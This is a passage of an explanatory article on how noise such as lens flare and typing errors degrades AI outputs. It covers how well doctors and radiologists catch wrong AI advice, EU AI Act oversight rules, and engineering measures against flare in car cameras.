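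In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies on AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cautions against applying these numbers to routine screening. The simulated system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. These differences could raise or lower c. Radiologists might take more care with real patients, but they might also become less suspicious of a system that is almost always right.

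The mammography experiment also had no readings without advice. Some of the images may have been hard to read correctly even without a wrong suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many right answers the wrong suggestions changed.

### Accuracy alone and the pull of the advice

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans from 20 cases twice, once with AI and once without. In some cases, the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these cases as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

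Two quantities determine the catch rate here. Let a be the share of these cases that a reader gets right alone, and s the share of those right answers that the wrong advice overturns. If wrong advice never leads anyone to the right answer, then

c = a × (1 − s).

For the inexperienced readers, a is 19/30 and s is 12/19, or 63 percent, so c is 7/30. For the moderately experienced readers, s is 22 percent. For the very experienced readers, s is zero, but c is still only 63 percent because they would have misjudged the other cases without any advice. Even a person the machine never influences can't catch more errors than their own skill allows. Noise that also obscures the person's view lowers a, so experience with automation bias can't fully compensate for the noise.

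An AI can also give wrong advice by flagging nothing, as when flare hides a crack from the software that inspects a bridge. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. By the same formula, s was about 45 percent.

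AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the same figures and adds that the radiologists spent less time looking at cancers the AI had missed. These results suggest that the engineer in the bridge example may look less carefully where the software has reported nothing, even if she checks every picture herself.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

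### Doctors who consulted ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

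Blinded reviewers gave the doctors' reasoning an average score of 84.9 percent in the group with error-free advice and 73.3 percent in the other group. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points. Doctors with error-free advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent in the other group.

The second pair of figures gives a rough estimate of c. The 76.1 percent is an average over three cases with wrong advice and three with sound advice. If the doctors did as well as the other group on the cases with sound advice, they were right about 62 percent of the time on those with wrong advice. Using the trial's adjusted difference in diagnoses, 18.3 points, gives about 54 percent instead.

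NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the doctors who avoided the errors may never have seen them. If so, c would be lower among the doctors who did see them.

A later trial suggests that c also depends on how a system presents its advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Doctors who also saw cues about each recommendation's reliability scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

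| Task and readers | Error in the advice | Right without advice | Right despite the error (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | Wrong category | Not measured | 20% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | Wrong category | Not measured | 25% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | Wrong category | Not measured | 46% |
| Brain scans, inexperienced | False alarm | 63% | 23% |
| Brain scans, moderately experienced | False alarm | 60% | 47% |
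| Brain scans, very experienced | False alarm | 63% | 63% |
| Breast screening, ten readers | Missed cancer | 71% | 39% |
| Written cases, trained doctors | Wrong diagnosis | Not measured | About 54–62% |

Even at the highest of these values, a person would reduce a model's harmful errors by less than a factor of three. The values all come from small studies with an unusually high rate of errors, and the tasks differ too much for a meaningful average. Still, they offer little support for assuming that a person catches nine errors in ten.

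### Errors from noise may be easier or harder to catch

These experiments were not designed to test errors caused by irrelevant noise. The mammography study used a simulated system, and the experimenters in the ChatGPT trials inserted the errors on purpose. The false alarms shown in the brain-scan study were harmless variations in the shape of an artery that really were in the image.

People might catch more of the errors caused by noise they can see, such as a streak of lens flare, because it gives them a reason to distrust the software. But errors from noise can also look ordinary. A doctor would have no reason to be suspicious of an extra space in a patient's message, and advice to rest at home may sound sensible even when it is wrong.

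Gourabathina and colleagues covered part of the question in each of two experiments. The first measured models' errors on altered messages, and the second measured how people judged altered messages without advice. To estimate c for noise, an experimenter could show doctors altered messages with the wrong advice a model gave in response. A second group would see wrong advice the same model gave for unaltered messages, and a third would see the messages without advice. Comparing the groups would show whether errors from noise are harder to catch and how much of the difficulty comes from the advice.

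### Why a person can make a good model worse

People also reject some correct advice, so a catch rate alone doesn't show whether they improve on the model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

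People may still do better with AI than without it. For example, if a model is right 90 percent of the time and a person 70 percent, a combined result of 80 percent is worse than the model's but better than the person's. The result also depended on which of the two was better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI when the AI was better.

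A simple calculation shows how this pattern can arise. Suppose a person catches half of a model's errors and wrongly rejects 10 percent of its correct recommendations. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, the two together are right only 88 percent of the time, because the person rejects far more correct recommendations than wrong ones. If the model is right 60 percent of the time, the two together are right 74 percent of the time.

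A person who improves the results in noisy conditions could therefore make them worse in clear ones. If glare lowered the model's accuracy from 95 to 60 percent on one day in 100, and the person's habits stayed the same, they would help on that day and make the results worse on the other 99. To do well in both conditions, they would have to know when the noise was present and trust the model less then.

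Doctors may also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, those without it had 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone had 92 percent. The trial didn't establish why access to GPT-4 made so little difference, but some doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

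### Human judgement is inconsistent too

A noisy model can still improve decisions if the people it advises are inconsistent themselves. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make human inconsistency the subject of their 2021 book *Noise*. They use the word for unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, not for errors in the input. They separate error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise².

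Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter of individual judgements around that average. If every doctor underestimates a risk by the same amount, the problem is bias. If some underestimate it and others overestimate it by as much, the errors cancel in the average, but each patient still gets a wrong estimate.

The medical students in the second experiment by Gourabathina and colleagues often disagreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. If yes and no were equally common answers, a kappa of 0.3 would mean that two students gave different answers in 35 percent of cases. Agreement among the models was somewhat higher. Typing errors and extra spaces changed the models' advice on home care in only about 7 percent of cases beyond their ordinary variation, so replacing a model with a randomly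 chosen student would not necessarily make the advice more consistent.

But disagreements between people have the advantage that a second opinion may reveal them. If thousands of clinics use the same model and it reacts badly to extra spaces, a second clinic may just repeat the error.

### When noisy advice improves decisions

Suppose the bridge engineer and her software each estimate the width of a crack. Both estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.10 mm. Averaging the two estimates reduces the standard deviation to 0.07 mm. Now suppose that on one day in 100, flare raises the standard deviation of the software's error to 0.30 mm. On those days, the average has a standard deviation of 0.16 mm, and the engineer would do better to ignore the software.

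Over all days, using the average still cuts her mean squared error almost in half, from 0.0100 to 0.0052, although on days with flare the error is two and a half times as large as her own. Whether that is acceptable depends on the tolerance threshold. It would be fine for planning next year's repairs, but not for a decision in which one large error could bring down the bridge.

In general, let σₚ be the standard deviation of the person's error, σₘ that of the model's error, and ρ the correlation between them. A simple average beats the person alone if

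(σₚ² + σₘ² + 2ρσₚσₘ) / 4 < σₚ².

If the model's errors are independent of the person's, the advice helps as long as the standard deviation of the model's errors is less than about 1.7 times that of the person's. The limit falls to 1.3 times if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 1 if they are perfectly correlated. Flare that misleads the software and the engineer in the same way therefore makes the advice less useful, even if the software's accuracy stays the same.

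For yes-or-no decisions, the benefit depends on how often the advice is wrong. Let g be the gain in a person's accuracy from right advice, ℓ the loss from wrong advice and p the share of advice that is wrong. The advice helps on average if

(1 − p) × g > p × ℓ.

The breast-screening readers' detection rate fell by 32 percentage points for cancers that the AI missed. If their rate rose by 4 points for the other cancers (an invented figure), the AI would help them find more cancers overall as long as it missed fewer than about one in nine.

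The best evidence that such gains can outweigh the losses comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with 105,934 women. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, which makes it less likely that the system diverted attention from dangerous tumours. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

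The findings of MASAI and the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues are compatible, because the trial measured average results with a real system and the experiment measured what happens when the advice is wrong. A screening programme can do better overall with AI and still miss some cancers that a radiologist would have found without it. If a faulty scanner, for instance, added noise that made wrong advice much more common at one clinic, that clinic could lose the benefit while the national average stayed good.

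### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

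It doesn't set a minimum catch rate. Awareness alone may not produce a high one, since the doctors in the ChatGPT trial had trained in critical evaluation and still did worse when given wrong advice. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped without solving the problem.

For systems that identify people remotely by their face or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person caught 60 percent of false matches and their mistakes were independent, 16 percent would get past both. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to make the same mistakes, and in the worst case 40 percent would get past both.

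These duties were due to begin for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, including many medical devices.

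## What reduces the risk, and by how much?

Engineers can reduce the risk from lens flare by keeping stray light off the sensor, making the software better at handling the light that gets through, adding a different type of sensor, or slowing the car when its cameras can't see. These measures differ greatly in how much they help.

### Less stray light on the sensor

An anti-reflective coating weakens ghost images by making the light reflected from its surface and the light reflected from the glass underneath cancel each other. As Kotp and Torki (2023) explain in *Toward Flare-Free Images*, when the coating is a quarter of a wavelength thick, the light reflected from the glass travels half a wavelength farther, so the crests of one wave meet the troughs of the other.

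A coating's thickness can be exactly right for only one colour and one angle. An ideal layer that cancels green light at 550 nanometres still leaves about a tenth of the original reflection of deep red light at 700 nanometres. Even an imperfect coating helps a lot. In the earlier example, cutting each of the two reflections from 4 to 0.5 percent makes ghosts 64 times fainter.

Coatings don't prevent scattering from dust or scratches, and they can wear off. In *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024) write that cameras on self-driving cars typically have simpler lenses without such coatings, because of limits on cost and size.

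A hood shades the lens from lamps or sun outside the frame. It can't block the sun inside the frame without hiding part of the road, so it offers little protection when a car drives straight towards a low sun. Alam and colleagues describe an experimental array of small electronic shutters in front of the lens that can block just the bright spot, though a closed shutter might also hide a pedestrian in the same direction as the sun.

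A high dynamic range (HDR) camera records a wider range of brightness, often by combining short exposures, which keep detail near the sun, with long ones, which keep detail in the shade. BSI, the British standards body, notes in a proposal for an international standard that flare is often the limiting factor in HDR imaging. Suppose a sensor can record brightness levels from 1 to 1,000,000, a headlight is at the top of that range, and the lens spreads haze at 1/10,000 of the headlight's brightness over the frame. The haze then has a level of 100, which is brighter than any detail between 1 and 100.

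Carmakers also need a way to compare cameras before buying them. The engineering association IEEE began work on a standard for this in 2016, under the project name P2020, and published it on 21 March 2025 (IEEE, 2025). The standard contains 284 pages of test methods for the image quality of car cameras (IEEE, *P2020*). *IEEE 2020*, by Imatest, a testing company that helped develop the standard, lists flare as one of seven indicators, along with noise, dynamic range and flicker.

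The standard has two main measures of flare, according to Imatest's *Stray Light (Flare) Documentation*. Normalized Flare compares the stray light with the camera's direct image of the lamp, while Flare Intensity compares it with an image of a matt reference surface. Without either reference, a more sensitive sensor could appear to have more flare because it records higher values.

A good flare score doesn't guarantee a low miss rate. Ma and colleagues found that pixel changes poorly predicted changes in a detector's confidence, so a carmaker still has to run its own detector on images from each lens. The standard BSI describes also sets no limit on acceptable flare.

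### Training on added light

Training on images with flare can help a detector use evidence that flare has distorted but not destroyed. The traffic-sign detectors trained on sun glare did much better in glare than those trained without it, although glare training was not the only difference in the comparison.

Feldman and colleagues tried the same approach with emergency lights. They had few night-time photographs of these lights, so they used a program to add red or blue glows at random positions to about 27,500 night-time driving images. They further trained three detectors on these and on ordinary daytime images, then tested the detectors on YouTube videos of real emergency vehicles.

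| Detector | Average score, before → after | Detections above 0.5, before → after | Detections above 0.7, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.80 | 71% → 91% | 44% → 76% |
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.54 | 51% → 89% | 33% → 1% |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.40 | 47% → 27% | 31% → 15% |

Only Faster R-CNN clearly improved, and SSD got worse. YOLOv3's scores moved closer together, which would help a system with a threshold of 0.5 but ruin one with a threshold of 0.7. When a neural network drew the lights used in training, YOLOv3's average was the same and the other two models' averages were lower.

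The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added lights. The original detectors were trained on everyday photographs, and the retrained ones were also trained on thousands of driving images. Without a detector trained on the same driving images minus the lights, nobody can tell how much of Faster R-CNN's gain came from the lights. The test also measured confidence but not false alarms, so the higher scores could have come with more detections of cars that weren't there.

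### Removing flare from the image

Flare-removal software is meant to reconstruct the clean image before it reaches the detector. *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General Purpose Pipeline and Multiple Light Sources* shows pictures in which this worked, but Feldman and colleagues got worse results when they tried four removal methods, including that one, on their YouTube videos. After removal, Faster R-CNN's average score went from 0.63 to between 0.44 and 0.59, and YOLOv3's went from 0.50 to between 0.30 and 0.51.

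Ma and colleagues measured a gain of about 0.04 in average precision for cars after removal, but they called that gain inflated. It therefore looks like a favourable case.

Flare removal can also erase things that matter, and a detector that runs afterwards can't report them. In examples from Ma and colleagues, the software made traffic lights nearly invisible or changed their colour. A red traffic light at night resembles flare because both are small bright spots with a glow around them.

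Flare-removal software works poorly when the lamp or sun is outside the frame. *LightsOut* predicts where the hidden light sources are and paints them in beyond the edge of the picture, so that existing removal methods can use them. For a car camera, a hood may be simpler, since it blocks light from those sources before it affects the image.

Alam and colleagues worked from the optics, photographing a tiny lamp to measure how a lens spreads light from one point across the sensor. Software can then calculate the stray light from each bright spot and subtract it, but it needs the spot's true brightness. If a headlight has a true brightness of 100,000 and the lens sends 1/10,000 of it to a nearby pixel, the stray light there is 10. But if the image can only record values up to 255, software that uses 255 as the headlight's brightness would subtract only about 0.03.

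To get around this, Alam and colleagues estimate the headlight's brightness from pixels that should be almost black. If such a pixel has a value of 10, the headlight must have a brightness of about 100,000. They report better results in several driving tasks, including detection and tracking. The method needs enough dark areas in the picture, so it suits headlights at night better than sun on a bright road.

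Speed is another difficulty. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, two removal methods took 191 and 201 milliseconds per frame, which limits a system to about five frames a second. A car at 65 mph travels almost 6 metres while one frame is processed. If the software needs six frames to confirm a pedestrian, removal alone takes more than one of the 1.4 seconds available in the earlier example.

Feldman and colleagues measured much shorter times, from 12 to 167 milliseconds, using different graphics cards and images reduced to 512 by 512 pixels. Faster chips will probably solve the speed problem, but they won't stop the software from erasing traffic lights.

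### Rescoring the detections instead

Ma and colleagues leave the image alone and adjust the detector's confidence scores. Their method has five steps:

1. The detector processes the flared image as usual but keeps even very weak candidates, with scores down to 0.0001.
2. The software cuts out the part of the image inside each candidate's box.
3. A small neural network estimates how strongly flare has affected that part and expresses the result as one number, m.
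4. A second, even smaller network combines m with the original confidence score, a, into a new score.
5. The system applies its detection threshold to the new score.

The new score is a log-likelihood ratio:

log [ p(a, m | real object) / p(a, m | no object) ].

The likelihood ratio compares how often real objects and false candidates produce a given pair of values, a and m. In the earlier example, a pedestrian under a streak scored 0.42 and a ghost image scored 0.45, so no threshold could keep the pedestrian and discard the ghost. If 3 percent of real objects and 1 percent of false candidates have values like the pedestrian's, her ratio is 3. If 1 percent of real objects and 4 percent of false candidates have values like the ghost's, its ratio is 0.25. A threshold between 0.25 and 3 then keeps the pedestrian and discards the ghost.

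To train the network that estimates m, Ma and colleagues first built a "teacher" that compared each flared cut-out with the same cut-out from the clean image. They then trained a "student" network to reproduce the teacher's output from the flared cut-out alone. A car can use only the student, because it never has the clean image.

| Object | Average precision, no rescoring | Rescored by the student | Rescored by the teacher |
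|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.643 | 0.653 | 0.659 |
| Pedestrians | 0.440 | 0.452 | 0.457 |
| Traffic lights | 0.519 | 0.540 | 0.543 |
| Bicycles | 0.357 | 0.380 | 0.390 |
| Motorcycles | 0.277 | 0.281 | 0.282 |

For cars, the gain was 1.0 percentage points with the student and 1.6 with the teacher. With the threshold set so that seven in ten reports were correct, the student version found about 12 more cars per 1,000. It took 19 milliseconds per frame, a tenth of the time removal took, and cutting out the boxes accounted for most of those 19 milliseconds.

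The method also improved four newer detectors on ordinary driving images, with gains between 0.001 and 0.026. Only a small share of those images contain flare, so a gain of 0.026 seems too large to come from flare alone. The detectors had trained on everyday photographs and the rescoring networks on driving images, so the rescoring may also correct mistakes that have nothing to do with flare. That would be useful, but it makes the benefit against flare harder to judge.

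Rescoring helps only with the milder kind of miss, in which a faint candidate remains. The most dangerous flare may leave nothing to rescore.

### Caracetamol

Feldman and colleagues' system, Caracetamol, combines removal with retraining. A neural network removes the effect of emergency lights from each frame. A retrained copy of the detector then runs on the result, while the original detector runs on the untouched frame. A final step merges the two sets of detections, keeping everything the original detector found.

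For YOLOv3, removal and retraining worked far better together than separately. The average score was 0.50 for the original detector, 0.48 with removal alone, 0.54 with retraining alone and 0.71 with both. The average lower end of its scores rose from 0.18 to 0.59. For Faster R-CNN, retraining produced nearly all the improvement, and adding removal raised the average only from 0.80 to 0.81. SSD improved from 0.49 to 0.56.

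Keeping the original detections protects against missing a traffic light that flare removal has erased, but it also keeps the original detector's false alarms and may add new ones. The published speed is optimistic because it includes only one detector, while the full design runs two. On the slower of two graphics cards, flare removal and one YOLOv3 detector took 26 milliseconds. Running the second detector afterwards on the same card would add about 21 milliseconds and reduce the rate from 38 to 21 frames a second.

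### Adding a second kind of sensor

Image software cannot recover a pedestrian from pixels that flare has saturated completely, but another sensor may still detect her. If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million.

Some misses have a common cause, such as mud over both sensors or an error in the software that processes their data. Let p be each sensor's miss rate and β the share of misses that come from a common cause. Then

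P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, this is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 5 in 100,000. That is about 50 times the rate for independent sensors.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both sensors miss, per million pedestrians | Improvement over one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 11 | 91 times |
| 5% | 51 | 20 times |
| 20% | 201 | 5 times |
| 100% | 1,000 | None |

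When β is 5 percent, the common cause accounts for 98 percent of the joint misses. Reducing the lidar's other misses would hardly help, so the engineers would do better to look for causes the sensors share. Two front cameras side by side are exposed to the same glare, so β could be close to 1 in those conditions. Radar and lidar send out their own radio waves or laser light, so they don't need daylight to detect a pedestrian. Sunlight can still add noise to a lidar's readings, and heavy rain can weaken both lidar and camera.

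### Cameras alone or mixed sensors?

The figures in the table are for a car that brakes if either sensor reports a pedestrian. If it brakes only when both do, it misses almost 2 in 1,000 pedestrians, which is worse than using one sensor. But a car that brakes on either report also brakes for the false alarms of both sensors. Much of the argument over camera-only cars is about this trade-off.

Musk objects that ordinary radar adds more noise than useful information, which is essentially a complaint about false alarms. Radar waves bounce off bridges, signs and parked cars, and these reflections can cause needless braking. If engineers prevent this by making the software ignore stationary objects, the radar won't help the car avoid a parked fire engine. Some of the Teslas that hit emergency vehicles had radar.

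Camera-only designs have other advantages. Alam and colleagues point out that road signs and markings are made for human eyes, that cameras have become cheaper, and that the neural networks that interpret images have improved quickly. A car needs cameras anyway to read the colour of a traffic light. Lower cost can also save lives by putting safety systems in more cars. An automatic brake that prevents 80 percent of certain collisions in 10 million cars does more good than one that prevents 95 percent in 2 million.

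The argument for combining different types of sensors is that they fail under different conditions. Ma and colleagues developed a remedy that uses only camera data, but they still call lidar or radar the more robust solution for objects that flare hides completely. Better cameras can make such cases rarer, but when an object is completely hidden, all information about it has to come from another source. Waymo's low crash rates are consistent with this argument but don't show how much of the benefit comes from the sensors.

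The case for mixed sensors is stronger for flare, provided that the software can act on the second sensor alone when the camera is blind. It doesn't have to do so all the time, and Ma and colleagues suggest using their estimate of flare to decide when to rely more on lidar or radar. Suppose a lidar reports a false object in one frame out of 10,000 and the camera records 30 frames a second. Braking on every lidar report would cause a false alarm about every six minutes. If the car acted on the lidar alone only in the one frame in 1,000 with severe flare, there would be a false alarm about every 93 hours, assuming that flare doesn't affect the lidar.

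### Detecting blindness and slowing down

An empty list of detected objects can mean that the road is clear or that the camera can't see it. To tell the difference, the software has to measure image quality separately from the detector's output. It could count saturated pixels, measure contrast, or use the number m from the rescoring method. Tesla's cars have software that does this, but in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it warned the driver too late or not at all.

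If the software hands control to a driver only after an obstacle appears, the driver may have no time to act. This could happen if, for example, the driver has been paying only loose attention to the road and needs five seconds to understand the situation and start braking.

| Speed | Distance covered in five seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 mph | 145 m | 60 m | 205 m |
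| 45 mph | 101 m | 29 m | 130 m |
| 25 mph | 56 m | 9 m | 65 m |

If the car can detect an obstacle 100 metres away, such a handover works at 25 mph but not at 45 or 65. The limit is about 36 mph. The car should therefore slow down when its view gets worse, without waiting for an obstacle, so that it can hand over with time to spare. A lower speed also helps if the handover fails, for instance because the same sun is dazzling the driver.

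A car with nobody at the wheel has to manage by itself. To stop within the distance it can see, it needs

vt + v²/2a ≤ d,

where v is its speed, t the time the software and brakes need to respond, a the braking rate and d the distance at which the detector can still recognise a pedestrian. With half a second to respond and braking at 7 m/s², the highest safe speed is 76 mph if d is 100 metres and 39 mph if flare shortens it to 30 metres. If d is zero, the car has to stop.

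Slowing down also takes distance: gentle braking at 2 m/s², which gives the traffic behind more time to react, needs about nine seconds and 180 metres to bring a car from 65 to 25 mph. If the glare begins suddenly after a bend, the car will drive part of that distance with impaired vision. Software could often avoid this by using a map and the time of day to calculate where the road turns towards the sun, then starting to slow before the bend.

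Stopping in the lane is a last resort because the car becomes an obstacle for other drivers, who may be unable to see it in the same glare. It is safer to leave the lane while the cameras still provide a clear enough view, or to use lidar to guide the car to the hard shoulder.

### Glare as a triggering condition

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when road vehicles work as designed, treats glare as a triggering condition, which is a circumstance that exposes a design weakness and so leads to dangerous behaviour. A camera that saturates in low sun always has that weakness, but it becomes dangerous only when the sun shines into the lens and someone is on the road.

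A self-test can find a fault such as a loose camera cable, and a mechanic can repair it. A camera blinded by the sun may pass the same test because every component works as intended, and replacing it with an identical camera would change nothing. Engineers instead have to improve the design or restrict the conditions in which the car may drive itself.

Under ISO 21448, developers identify triggering conditions, test how the car behaves in them, and look for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. The Arizona crash is a reason to test combinations, such as glare with people standing in the road after a collision. Developers still have to choose the tolerance threshold, because the standard doesn't prescribe one figure for every function.

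### Which measures suit which use

In the earlier example of emergency braking, noise prevented one braking decision in 1,000 and the limit was 2 in 100,000, so the carmaker would have to eliminate 98 percent of the errors. A gain of one or two points in average precision is far too small for that. Adding a lidar with the 5 percent common-cause share would cut the rate to about 5 in 100,000, which is two and a half times the limit. If slowing down in glare then let the car recover from two out of three of the remaining misses, the rate would be 1.7 in 100,000, just within the limit. The carmaker therefore needs both measures, and has to check that the same conditions don't defeat them together.

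An advisory tool can use simpler measures. Software that looks for cracks in a bridge could show the engineer the original photograph with a box around the supposed crack, so that she might see that the line continues into the sky. Showing her only a cleaned photograph would be a mistake, because the software could remove a real crack or the streak that would have made her suspicious. A warning that the picture contains flare may also help. In the second ChatGPT trial, doctors made better diagnoses when they saw cues about the reliability of each recommendation.

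The engineer can also order the afternoon flight. If flare produces a false crack in one morning picture out of 1,000, and an afternoon picture has the same chance of an independent error at the same spot, both would be wrong once in a million pairs. If the crack looks too serious to wait for the afternoon, she can close the bridge until the drone has flown again.
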